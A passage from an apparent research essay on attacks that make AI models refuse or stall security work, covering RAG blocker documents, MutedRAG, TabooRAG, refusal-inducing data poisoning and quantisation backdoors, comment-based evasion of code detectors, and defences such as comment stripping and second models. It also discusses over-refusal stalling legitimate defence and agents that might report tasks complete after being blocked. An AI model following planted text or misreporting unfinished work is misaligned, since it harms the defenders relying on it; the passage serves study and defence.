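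The researchers also tried two existing defences. One makes random changes to each request to try to break the string, and the other adds a protective text found by a separate optimisation. These lowered the attack's success rate to 40% at best, and they made the classifier less accurate even without an attack. With the protective text, or with one form of the random changes, it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

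### Blocker documents

In the experiments on templates, the attacker needs access to the victim's software, for example through a security hole or a malicious template that the victim downloads. Systems that fetch documents are easier for outsiders to access. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents before the model answers. It computes an embedding for the question and for each document, picks the k documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model with the question.

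In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system can be stopped from answering a chosen question by adding one "blocker document" to the collection it searches. A business might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary. They also list a company's network logs among the collections that outsiders can write to, the case closest to a defender's work.

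A blocker has two parts. One matches the question so that the search finds the document, and the other stops the system from answering. The researchers optimised the second part by repeatedly changing it, asking the target system the question, and keeping changes that brought the response closer to a chosen non-answer. Each blocker took an average of 160 rounds of 32 variants, or roughly 5,000 queries.

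The search component fetched the blocker more than 97% of the time. Across six small open-weight models and two collections of questions, the blockers stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it could answer before the attack. Llama 2 7B was among the easiest models to block, at 58% to 72%, and Mistral 7B was among the hardest, at 28% to 45%.

Many of these failures were not safety refusals. The researchers tried to make the model respond that the documents lacked the information, that an answer could be harmful, or that an answer would be false or misleading. They counted any failure to answer as a success, whatever reason the model gave. The system's own instructions also told the model to say "I don't know" when it couldn't answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily a planted document can suppress an answer than of how easily it can trigger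 a safety refusal.

Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable. Llama 2 7B, which led a public safety ranking, was the easiest to block of the models they compared. This could be because the blockers exploit caution, but they compared only three models, which also differ in other respects.

The blockers transferred poorly between models. A document optimised for one of the six models stopped at most 19% of the answers from another, and at most 13% from larger or commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Optimising directly against commercial models worked a little better, blocking answers to one of ten questions on GPT-4o and three of ten on each of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

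The documents were also easy to detect, because the optimised part was gibberish. A standard measure of how unnatural a text looks is its *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Ordinary documents in the test averaged 15.9 and blockers 290.6, so a filter could separate them almost perfectly. Such a filter would probably work less well on malware, because obfuscated code and long encoded strings are also hard for a language model to predict.

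Rewording the question before the search was also an effective defence, cutting the blockers' success rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the model and the kind of non-answer. But when there was no attack, rewording stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of questions, while letting it answer a similar share that it hadn't answered before. In one case, the rewording translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama 2 replied about Passover.

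Training a model to ignore instructions inside documents gave mixed results in a test with 20 questions. One such method, StruQ, protected well against documents that openly ordered the model not to answer, but optimised blockers became more successful in eight of nine settings. Another, SecAlign, kept their success rates between 5% and 20%. An optimised blocker contains no instruction for the model to ignore, which would explain StruQ's failure.

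### MutedRAG

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, tested a method much closer to the weapons comments in malware. Their attack, MutedRAG, plants a document that matches the user's question and also contains a prohibited request taken from a public collection of 100 harmful behaviours. A little text around the request directs the model's attention to it. If the model responds to the planted request instead of the user's question, its safety training makes it refuse.

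In its simplest form, MutedRAG needs no optimisation and uses one document for each question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, it stopped 94.7% of GPT-3.5's answers and 79.3% of GPT-4's. Its success rate against GPT-4 was only about 25% on each of two sets of simpler questions. HotpotQA may be easier to attack because the system often has too little information to answer. Without an attack, the system failed to answer 43% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 13% in each of the other sets.

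An attacker who knows how the search component works can target several similar questions with one document. The researchers needed about 785 documents to target 4,232 questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-3.5 refused to answer 91.9% of those questions. By contrast, none of Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents was ever retrieved for any question except the one it targeted.

MutedRAG documents also had high perplexity, because the text changes abruptly from the user's subject to the prohibited one. Rewording the question did not help. Deleting exact duplicates did not help either, because each document began differently. The rest of each document followed a common pattern, so a search for repeated passages might have found them, but Suo and colleagues did not test this.

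### The same attacks on newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated both attacks on nine models, most of them much newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the attacks with their own method, TabooRAG. The table shows how often four of the models failed to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Model | Blocker documents | MutedRAG | TabooRAG |
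|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.7% | 74.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.8% | 13.1% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6% | 11.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 5.6% | 76.3% |

MutedRAG lost most of its effect on the newer models. On GPT-5.2, it succeeded 2.0% to 5.6% of the time across three sets of questions, although the search retrieved the planted document at least 80% of the time. The model usually answered the user's question even with the prohibited request in its context. This agrees with Guzmán Lorenzo's results for inert text and suggests that newer models are better at distinguishing a planted request from the user's own.

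That improvement may not help where a separate classifier blocks the response. Li and colleagues didn't test any Claude or Gemini models. Their low rates for MutedRAG are good evidence about the models they tested, but they don't show that weapons text has stopped working on every hosted service.

TabooRAG plants documents that give a false reason why answering the user's question would be harmful, biased or legally restricted. The documents contain no prohibited request and no instruction to refuse. In the paper's example, a user asks a harmless question about someone's identity, and a planted document contains a false court record that protects that person's identity. The model then declines because answering would appear to break a rule.

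TabooRAG stopped 68.5% to 94.5% of GPT-5.2's answers, depending on the set of questions. The researchers optimised the documents on a substitute system and never queried the target. Documents developed on the small Llama 3 8B blocked 83.3% of GPT-5.2's answers, so they transferred far better than the older blockers. GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents and judged whether an answer counted as a refusal, which may have favoured the attack on that model. But the method worked on all nine models, and people checked a sample of the judgements.

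Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that different companies train their models to refuse for much the same reasons. As evidence, they show that the same documents tend to block models from different companies. They could predict whether a document would block a given model from which other companies' models it had blocked, with an average AUC of 0.80. But some questions may simply be easier to block, for example because the honest documents contain weak evidence. The researchers controlled for the wording of the question and the planted document, but not for the strength of that evidence.

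TabooRAG documents read like ordinary prose, so their perplexity overlapped with that of genuine documents. Prompt-Guard, a filter for injected instructions, also missed most of them. The filter worked much better against WDoS, an older method that combines a safety warning with an order to refuse. It cut the share of GPT-5.2's answers that WDoS blocked on HotpotQA from 87.7% to zero. Having the model check its own refusal barely reduced TabooRAG's success, because the false document also gave the model a reason to stand by the refusal.

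Planted documents can also make a model give a useless answer without refusing. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, optimised documents that made models discuss the subject fluently but avoid any definite conclusion, typically by inventing disagreements between sources. This worked on at least 79% of questions on three older open-weight models, with open failures below 15%. Standard refusal classifiers flagged almost none of these answers. The researchers attribute the effect to safety training, though a careful model should hedge when its sources conflict. For a security team, such an answer would be degraded assistance deliberately caused by an attacker.

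An attacker may also prevent a verdict by delaying it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Shield to Target* by making the guardrails that check an AI agent's actions reason for too long to be useful.

### Malware files and security logs

None of these experiments used malware or security logs, and some of the differences help an attacker while others hinder one. A malware author doesn't need the file to appear in search results, because the scanner sends it straight to the model. The author also writes nearly everything the model will read, whereas a single blocker document appears alongside several legitimate ones.

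However, TabooRAG's high success rates are likely to fall when the model has reason to distrust the text, though nobody has measured by how much. The attack depends on the model believing a false restriction. A question-answering system presents its documents as reference material, while a scanner normally tells the model that the file is suspect. A warning in the prompt made Choi and colleagues' false stories less effective, and Guzmán Lorenzo's legal threats, which resemble TabooRAG's false restrictions, did not stop Claude.

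Log analysis is closer to the tested systems, because a team may let an AI assistant search a large log and pass only the relevant entries to the model. An intruder's actions create some of those entries. The intruder would have to predict the investigator's questions, but not their exact wording. After Li and colleagues reworded the questions, TabooRAG still blocked 74% of GPT-5.2's answers on Natural Questions and 44% on MS-MARCO, a set of more varied web queries. Investigators also tend to ask similar questions, such as which accounts an intruder used.

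### Refusals planted in training data

An attacker who can influence a model's training can make it refuse work without putting anything dangerous-looking in a file. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early attack that mixes refusals of harmless questions into the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. The trained models refused questions they had never seen and gave reasons that fitted each one. A user could easily mistake such a refusal for ordinary caution.

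Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train its models to refuse safe requests. After training on ten poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe requests. After training on 20 examples that also taught it a backdoor, it refused 77.8% of requests containing the trigger, which was a bland sentence about following instructions. This figure applies only when the attacker has also put the trigger into the request, although the paper describes it as a universal denial of 78% of requests. The same attacks on GPT-4o produced refusal rates of only 2.3% and 12.5%.

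A more selective attack makes the model refuse one subject and work normally on everything else. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse questions about groups such as lawyers, gamers or members of a political party. To keep the refusals narrow, they also trained the models on normal answers to the same questions about other groups. With 2% of the training data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of questions on the chosen subjects. With 12% poisoned, four older models refused about 88% to 90% of questions on the chosen subjects and only around 2% of questions on others.

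The attack evaded a method for detecting tampering from a model's internal state. It also requires little computing power, because the attacker trains only an *adapter*, a small add-on that changes how an existing model behaves. People share adapters on public platforms, so a victim might install a poisoned one even if the attacker has no access to the victim's systems.

For a security team, the equivalent would be a model that analyses most malware correctly but refuses anything related to one attacker's tools. None of these studies tried to build one. The possibility matters most to teams that run open-weight models because commercial services refuse some of their work, since these teams may download models and adapters from people they don't know.

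Testing a downloaded model before use may also miss the problem if the team then deploys a compressed copy. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes an attack that appears only after *quantisation*, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In tests on two small models, the poisoned versions refused fewer than 2.3% of instructions at full precision, about as few as the originals, but up to 39.1% after quantisation.

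## What happens after the refusal

When a model refuses to analyse a file, the program that called it still has to decide whether to let the file in, hold it back, send it to another automated check or pass it to a person. With the same model and the same trigger, this choice can determine whether most of the malware gets in or almost none. ESET advises businesses to find out where a model sits in their chain of decisions and what happens when it refuses or can't finish.

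### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model misses 10% of malware when nobody interferes with it. An attacker adds a trigger that makes the model refuse 80% of the time, and the model still misses 10% of the malware in the files it does read. The share of malware that gets through is

r · s + (1 − r) · m

Suppose the model refuses to check 80% of malware files and misses 10% of the rest. If the program treats a refusal as a clean verdict, all the refused malware gets in, and the total that gets through is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 82%. If the program sends refused files to a second check that misses 15% of malware, the total is 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 14%.

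| What the program does with a refused file | Gets through if the model refuses 80% | Gets through if the model refuses 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it in | 82% | 42% |
| Holds it back | 2% | 7% |
| Sends it to a second check that misses 15% | 14% | 12% |
| Sends it to a person who misses 5% | 6% | 8% |

The last column uses the 35% that Fetterman reports for the best evasion techniques, to give a sense of scale. That figure doesn't measure refusals, so the real refusal rate could be higher or lower.

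Without the trigger, 10% of the malware gets through. The trigger changes that share by r · (s − m), so it lets in more malware only if whatever handles the refused files misses a larger share of the malware than the model does. In the example, a person handles those files and misses less than the model, so the trigger reduces the amount of malware that gets through. The attacker can still gain time or cost the defender money.

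The small rise from 10% to 14% assumes that the second check runs only after a refusal. Suppose the company instead ran both checks on every file and blocked anything that either one flagged. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, only 1.5% of malware would get through without an attack. The trigger would raise that to 12.3%, about eight times as much, because most files would face one check instead of two.

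### Letting the file in

A program can fail open even if nobody decided that it should. Cohen describes a scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found". A program would do this if it raised an alarm only when the reply contained the word "malicious", or if it skipped any reply it couldn't interpret. A refusal would then let malware through, however good the model is at recognising it.

Timing can have the same effect. The Shai-Hulud sample that Cohen examined started from a preinstall hook, a command that npm runs as soon as someone installs the package. If a scanner lets the installation go ahead while it waits for a verdict, the malware runs before the refusal arrives. The sample also suppressed its errors, so the installation would succeed even if the malicious part broke. A developer would then have neither a scanner warning nor a failed installation to investigate.

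Getting past a scanner is one step in an attack. Cisco Talos argued in an August 2026 newsletter that attackers have to evade monitoring at every step, while a defender needs to notice them only once. The 82% in the example is therefore only the attacker's success rate at one check, and other tools may still catch the malware when it starts stealing passwords. The defender's advantage shrinks if a company uses the same hosted model to scan packages, sort alerts and investigate break-ins, because the same safeguard could then fail at all three.

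### Holding the file back

Failing closed keeps out all the refused malware, but it also blocks any harmless file that the model refuses. An attacker can exploit this by putting a trigger in something the victim needs. For example, someone who got a comment accepted into a popular open-source package could make scanners refuse its next release, which might fix a security hole. There is no public report of anyone doing this. The attacker would have the same aim as the merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's customers.

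Ordinary over-refusals add to the problem. Suppose a company checks 1,000 packages a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the model refuses 2% of the harmless ones. The company then holds about 20 harmless packages a day and at most 10 malicious ones. Its developers are waiting for those packages, and reviewers will find that most are harmless. If the reviewers start releasing packages without looking, held malware will get through after a delay. In the worked example, releasing half of the held malware would raise the share of malware that gets through from 2% to 42%.

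Holding something also makes sense only before it has entered. When a model refuses to read the logs of a break-in, the intruder is already inside. The closest equivalent is to disconnect the affected machines, which might stop the intruder but would also stop the machines' normal work. If the system disconnected them automatically whenever the model failed to answer, anyone who could get refusal-triggering text into the logs could cause an outage. A security team therefore has good reason to leave that decision to a person.

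### Sending it to another automated check

Cohen advises treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to static analysis (examining code without running it), a sandbox or a person. ESET similarly says that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that missing output should trigger further checks.

The next check doesn't have to use a language model. Cohen lists several signs that showed the Shai-Hulud sample was malicious without one. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data for programmers and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a command on installation. It also depended on Bun, which such a package would not normally need.

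Malware authors also have the most practice at evading conventional tools, and security teams adopted language models partly because those tools struggle with obfuscated code. An attacker who expects to make the model refuse can choose malware that is good at evading the other checks. In the worked example, half of that malware would get through if the second check missed 60% of it instead of 15%.

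A second language model may refuse too. If it refused half the files it received and the program treated those files as clean, 48% of the malware would get through, even though the second model missed only 15% of the malware it read. The program therefore also needs a rule for a second refusal.

In its opinion piece on the "safety penalty", Cisco Talos describes a gateway that detects refusals and reroutes those prompts to a smaller model without such restrictions, which the security team controls. The team has to maintain two systems and make sure that both models interpret prompts the same way. The gateway also gives the attacker some influence over which model judges the file. The choice of model can matter a great deal, since the false stories that drew 30 clean verdicts from Gemini in tests by Choi and colleagues drew none from Claude. The gateway reroutes only what it recognises as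 a refusal, so a prompt that gets a vague answer instead of an explicit refusal may never reach the other model.

Extra checks cost money and take time even when they work. In its comparison of models for log analysis, Cisco Talos divided the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of complete sets of reports. Among the ten best configurations, a set of four reports cost $0.39 to $55.48 and took 3 to 34 minutes. Fable, which Talos left out of the ranking, needed 31 attempts to deliver 10 evaluations.

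If an attacker could impose Fable's ratio on the most expensive configuration, a set of reports could cost more than $160. Running the retries one after another could take more than an hour and a half. These are upper estimates, because an attempt that a safeguard stops early costs less than a complete one. Tripling the cost of the cheapest configuration would add less than a dollar.

### Passing the case to a person

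*Escalation* means passing a case from the automated system to a person. A person can recognise that planted text about weapons is irrelevant and keep reading, so escalation may catch malware that every automated check misses. But it uses analysts' time, which is the defender's scarcest resource. If each file takes 20 minutes, an analyst can clear 24 in an eight-hour day. An attacker who submitted 240 files with triggers would give that analyst ten days of work, and a dangerous file could be anywhere in the queue.

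The delay matters most when an intruder is already inside. The Cisco Talos newsletter warns that refusals can slow or halt investigations run by AI agents. It says the system should flag such cases for a person, but that human intervention takes time and may give the attacker "breathing room". The newsletter argues this but does not measure the delay.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how long the delay could be. If the company had been unable to switch to an open-weight model, the log analysis its agents did in hours might have taken days. The company does not say how long the switch took.

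The dates suggest that the refusals did little to prolong the intrusion. According to Forlini, the attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and involved about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the log it analysed contained more than 17,000 events. The log therefore seems to cover all or nearly all of the attack, so the analysis probably took place when the attack was over or almost over. A slower analysis could still have helped the intruder, because the team needed the analysis to identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and a stolen credential works until someone revokes it.

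Escalation also depends on someone being available. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. For organisations without a security team on duty around the clock, ESET recommends managed detection and response, a service it sells in which outside experts investigate suspected incidents.

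Losses can grow while a company responds to an attack, as a break-in in October 2026 shows. Сизов (2026) reports in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* that attackers got into an old system belonging to OpenCode, an open-source AI programming agent. The breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's online console, where some had stored keys to paid AI services. Some users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and a few reported more than $1,000.

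Сизов writes that the response exposed a growing problem, which is that companies without vetted access to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks. But the article describes no specific refusal or resulting delay, so it is weak evidence that refusals added to the losses.

An attacker may also try to trigger human review without causing a refusal. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need a person's approval and exploit the delay. Suppose an agent can block a suspicious internet address by itself but needs permission to shut down the payment server. An intruder who operates from that server ensures that the most effective response must wait for approval, even though the model has made no mistake and the approval rule is sensible.

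ESET presents this delay as a possibility and reports no case of it. To plan it, the intruder would have to know or guess which actions need approval. If the defender's program escalates every refusal, the intruder could use a trigger to cause the same delay without knowing that.

### When the defender is an agent

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals harm autonomous agents more than people, because an agent can't rephrase a refused request and try again. At the refusal rates from the student competition, 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for hardening, an agent that had to do both would complete both only 37% of the time, assuming the refusals are independent. This figure is only illustrative, because the rates come from 2024 models answering single questions. Even low refusal rates add up over a long task. An agent that makes ten requests, each with a 2% chance of refusal, has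 an 18% chance of being refused at least once.

Some agents can retry after a refusal, depending on the program around them. Cisco Talos, for example, allowed some retries when it ran its log analysis through Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Retrying may not be enough, since half of Fable's planned evaluations never produced a result. If the planted text stays in the conversation, it can also block later requests, as Anthropic's test string did. An agent that keeps rewording a refused request until it gets an answer behaves much like someone attempting a jailbreak, so the provider may treat its requests as a jailbreak attempt.

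Campbell and colleagues also worry that the standing instructions developers give defensive agents could make refusals more common. These instructions are likely to state that the agent has authority to analyse threats, and in the competition the models refused more of the prompts that claimed authorisation. The researchers did not test the effect of standing instructions, which may affect a model differently from a claim in a student's question.

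In at least one documented case, an agent stopped partway through security work. *Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a security review in which Codex did a decent job of mapping the ways someone might attack the team's software, then refused to go beyond a certain point. The team completed the review with its own open-source agent program, OpenWorker, running the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

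Codex was only reviewing code, and because the review was planned, the team noticed the refusal and had time to change tools. A refusal could do more damage when an agent is changing a system. In a hypothetical case, a refusal that stops an agent after it disables an old firewall rule but before it adds the replacement could leave the machine more exposed than it was at the start.

An attacker's agents may not be interrupted by refusals. Forlini reports that most of the intruder's actions at Hugging Face failed, but that the agents kept trying other routes until they found ones that worked. A defending agent that gives up at its first refusal would be at a disadvantage against an opponent that keeps trying.

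The most worrying possibility is that an agent reports a task complete despite a refusal. This could happen when one agent divides an investigation among several others. If a safeguard blocks the agent reading the mail server's logs, the coordinating agent may receive an empty or very short reply and write its summary from the other agents' replies. A reader would see no evidence of an intrusion on the mail server, even though no model had analysed its logs.

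Campbell and colleagues predicted this kind of failure but did not measure it, and no public incident report describes a defending agent failing this way after a refusal. In the closest documented case, the test string stopped the Wikipedia agent without an error message, but the agent went silent and did not claim to have finished.

MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that when outside investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the Hugging Face incident, the agents repeatedly omitted evidence and were overconfident. Refusals did not cause those omissions, but a similar agent might be just as confident about logs that a safeguard had stopped it from reading.

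A fairly simple test would be to give an agent ten logs, put a trigger in one of them and check whether the agent discloses in its final report that it did not finish reading that log. The Talos experiment comes close, because a round counted only if all four agents delivered a valid report, so a missing report could not go unnoticed. But an agent could skip some of the 88 files and still deliver a report in the right format.

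## Defences that keep the safeguard

Sending a refused file elsewhere limits the harm, but the defender still loses the model's analysis. A defender can also try to prevent the refusal, or make up for it, without changing the model's safety rules. In 2026, researchers tested several ways to do this, mostly against text planted to cause a wrong verdict. None of these tests measured how well a defence prevents refusals.

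### Marking the file as data

Cohen advises giving the model the file inside a clearly fenced block and stating that its contents are material to analyse, not a request. Fetterman likewise says that text inside a sample should always count as evidence and never as an instruction. This takes almost no effort, and defenders can do it without the model developer's help.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, tested two defences on small harmless programs with text planted in them. Two models proposed the unsafe action that the text called for in 35 of 40 cases when the prompt mixed the text with everything else, and in 15 when the prompt presented it only as data. A separate program then compared each proposed action with what the analyst had allowed. It denied all 15 and approved all 40 legitimate requests. Such a check is hard to fool because it applies fixed rules, but it can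 only stop actions, so it can't supply an analysis that a model has refused to write.

Choi and colleagues also had only partial success when they warned Gemini about attacker-controlled text. With the warning, Gemini still gave 22 of 35 malicious programs a verdict milder than "malicious", compared with 31 without it.

An attacker who can study the defence does better. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested this in a paper also called *ALIBI* but unrelated to the one by Choi and colleagues. They attacked four AI detectors that look for vulnerabilities in code. A language model wrote code containing a real bug and added a comment claiming the bug could not occur. It then read the detector's explanation and revised the comment for up to five rounds. The table shows how often the attack made a detector call code safe after correctly finding the bug.

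| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to distrust all comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Separate first analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter that removes unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The instruction to distrust comments made little difference to three of the four detectors. The detectors often acknowledged the instruction, and some later repeated the comment's claim as fact. But this attacker could run the detector privately and read its reasoning, which someone attacking a company's internal scanner normally can't do. A fixed comment that declared the code safe worked in only 3% to 17% of cases.

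Fencing off the file as data may not stop a safety classifier from flagging it, because the classifier reads the whole input and treats the fence as ordinary text around a passage about weapons. A provider could train its classifier to ignore fenced material, but people attempting jailbreaks would then put their requests inside a fence.

The warning might even cause refusals, because it tells the model that an attacker wrote the file. A similar security framing made Claude refuse Guzmán Lorenzo's harmless program. A team should therefore test the wording on ordinary files before relying on it.

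### Removing text before the model reads it

A program can delete comments before the file reaches the model. In Hades and GuardBreaker, this would remove the trigger, the weapons text, from the input of both the model and the classifier. *Adversarial deception* (2026), a study by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, calls comment removal "trivial but highly effective", though it reports no measurement of it.

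The filter in the table is more selective. It uses a separate language model to delete comments that the model can't confirm from the visible code. The filter had the best results of the four, but its test was easier because Wu and Nita-Rotaru replayed comments written to fool the detectors and did not let the attacker adapt to the filter. The filter's model may also refuse when it reads a refusal trigger. An ordinary parser doesn't have this problem because it separates comments from code by the rules of the programming language.

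Removing comments also destroys evidence. Fetterman could trace one comment from FRUITSHELL to nine unrelated scripts only because it had not been removed. Wu and Nita-Rotaru chose not to delete all comments because earlier research had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. The loss is probably smaller with malware, because malware writers have little reason to explain their code honestly. A team can avoid most of the loss by stripping comments only from the copy that goes to the model and keeping the original for other tools.

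The attacker can respond by moving the text from the comments into the program's data, as Skynet's author did. Deleting all such data would also delete the web addresses where malware sends stolen passwords, and investigators need those addresses.

Defenders can also search for known triggers. Frichette recommends filtering Anthropic's old test string out of user input, stored documents and tool output. An exact search is enough for a fixed string, but it fails when the attacker can vary the text.

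In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) tested 20 compiled programs, each containing planted text that made an AI agent describe a different program. A small change of format hid all 20 from a pattern search. It also weakened the attacks, but 8 of the 20 still worked on a small model and 10 on a larger one. A trained classifier caught all 20 in both formats when it read the list of text stored in each program. Its published scores imply that it also flagged about 3% of harmless texts.

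### Whether planted text is always detectable

A filter for planted text has to check everything that enters the model's prompt, including what its tools return. Fetterman argues that planted text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". The premise is nearly right, since a model can react only to text it can read, but an AI agent may unscramble text that was scrambled in the original file. The readable trigger then first appears in the output of the agent's tool, after any check of that file. ESET warns that tools for unpacking and deobfuscating files also widen the attack surface because attackers may be able to hijack them to run malware.

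A filter can read planted text without recognising it as an attack. Crawford and McClure ran an automated search for planted text that would fool both their classifier and the agent. In one test, the classifier and the agent both read the same output from a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code. The search still succeeded for 13 of the 20 programs, but it had access to the classifier's scores, which a real attacker might not have.

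The short strings that Zhang, Xiong and Mao optimised against Llama Guard 3 are even harder to recognise. They consist only of English words and contain neither references to weapons nor instructions to an AI, so a filter that looks for those will miss them.

Functional decoys, such as the malware-like functions that Claude refused to work on for Guzmán Lorenzo, contain no message, so they fall outside Fetterman's argument, which concerns malware with natural-language instructions. In a second experiment with code, *Acoda* (2026), which aims to protect legitimate programs from AI analysis, gave ten programs an extra block that resembles a security vulnerability. Two small models were each asked to analyse every program three times, and both refused in some runs, but fewer than half. The block also contained a comment with an instruction not to analyse the code, so the test doesn't show whether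 the code alone would have caused refusals.

A comment remover would leave such a block in place. Removing the block is harder, because the filter must first work out that the block never runs. If the decoy does run, the filter has to decide which functions matter, which is what the defender wanted the model to do. But code that openly imitates ransomware may cause a conventional scanner to block the file, so decoys are probably more useful for obstructing an investigation than for getting a package past a scanner.

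Fetterman's claim holds best for known real attacks, where the text is long, readable and out of place. A simple search of source code for weapons vocabulary would probably find most of this text today.

### Splitting the file into parts

Even a well-disguised trigger has to cause a refusal, so a defender can use the refusal to locate it. The scanner divides the file and sends each part in a separate request. If only one part contains the trigger, the model can still analyse the others, and the analyst knows to examine the part it refused. Cutting the Hades file after line 99 would separate the planted comment from the malicious program.

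Cloudflare's study gives some reason to expect that models analyse code better in smaller parts. The company sent seven models a total of 18,400 requests to analyse 100 malicious or abusive scripts. The models detected nearly all of the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, in which large amounts of legitimate library code surrounded the malicious part. Cloudflare recommends choosing carefully which code to send when a file is too long. The company did not test splitting files, and the large scripts may have been harder for other reasons.

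An attacker can respond by repeating the trigger throughout the file, but repetition makes the text more conspicuous, at least when the text makes false claims of safety. In Cloudflare's tests, comments with such claims worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file. The average detection rate then fell from 67% to 53%. When they made up more than a quarter of the file, the rate was 99%.

But Cloudflare's 99% figure excludes answers that did not follow the required format, such as the garbled text and refusals that some of the most advanced models returned at 1,000 or more comments. Those failures could be enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent a verdict.

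Splitting a file also gives a model more chances to refuse by mistake. The Hades file would split into 54 parts of 100,000 bytes each. If a model wrongly refused 1% of parts, each independently, a harmless file of that size would have a 42% chance of at least one refusal. The parts may also make little sense alone. Malware can keep scrambled data in one place and the code that unscrambles it in another. Almost all of the Hades program is also on a single line, which a scanner would have to cut.

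### Tools that need no language model

Conventional tools can't refuse on safety grounds because they have no rules about forbidden subjects. The passage on Hades that Schneier quotes lists searches for known byte patterns, entropy checks and parsing among the methods that still work. Entropy checks measure how random the data looks, which can reveal encrypted or compressed content. A parser can show that a program assembles a long string and then runs it as code, regardless of what is written in the comments above it.

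Adding material to a file can disrupt these tools too. Choi and colleagues inserted their false story into 50 malicious Windows programs. Microsoft's Windows Defender had detected 39 of them before the change, but missed 10 of those 39 afterwards. Defender doesn't interpret the story, so the researchers attribute the missed detections to changes in the file's structure and stored text. They did not test whether neutral filler would have had the same effect. Defender detected none of their 40 Linux samples before the change, so a conventional tool can be a poor substitute when a model refuses.

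Text that never runs should not affect what a sandbox records, but malware can check for a sandbox and hide its behaviour. According to Check Point, Skynet combined several such checks with its message to AI analysts.

*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for defeating these checks. The system examines records of malware that stopped early and uses open-weight language models to write rules that get the malware past the check. On 334 real samples, it made 47% more identifications of malware families than existing analysis platforms. But the models have to read traces of real malware, so a refusal could also interrupt the repair of the sandbox.

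### A second model with different safeguards

ESET recommends checking code with several layers of tools and more than one model. Cohen's test supports using more than one model to deal with refusals, since three other models analysed the file that Claude's guardrail blocked. A second model can help even if its safeguards are just as strict, as long as different content triggers them.

How much a second model helps depends on whether the two models refuse the same files. If a trigger makes each model refuse 80% of files, independently, both refuse 64% of them. If they always refuse the same files, both refuse 80%, and the second model adds nothing. The similarities that Li and colleagues found between companies' models suggest that the real overlap is greater than chance. A second model that the trigger makes refuse only 10% of files is much better, because both can then refuse at most 10%,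 whatever the overlap.

An attacker can put several messages in one file, such as a weapons request for one model and a false story for another. The Hades comment already combined weapons requests with false instructions. But to be sure of stopping every check, the attacker needs to know which models the defender uses, and each extra message gives a filter something else to find.

The models should also reach their verdicts separately. VulTrial, one of the detectors that Wu and Nita-Rotaru attacked, has several agents debate whether code is vulnerable, and it was the only detector that failed every time. In 70% of the successful attacks, the planted comment persuaded the agent looking for bugs. In the rest, the agent assigned to defend the code used the comment to win the argument. All of VulTrial's agents ran on GPT-4o, so the result shows a danger of debate but provides little evidence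 about mixing models.

Agreement can mislead even without a debate. Santos-Grueiro used three reverse-engineering tools that each displayed the same planted text. A rule that counted their reports separately accepted all 32 false claims as confirmed. When the rule grouped reports from the same source, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones. By the same reasoning, two models that rely on the same planted comment provide only one piece of evidence that a file is safe.

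### Treating the refusal as a warning

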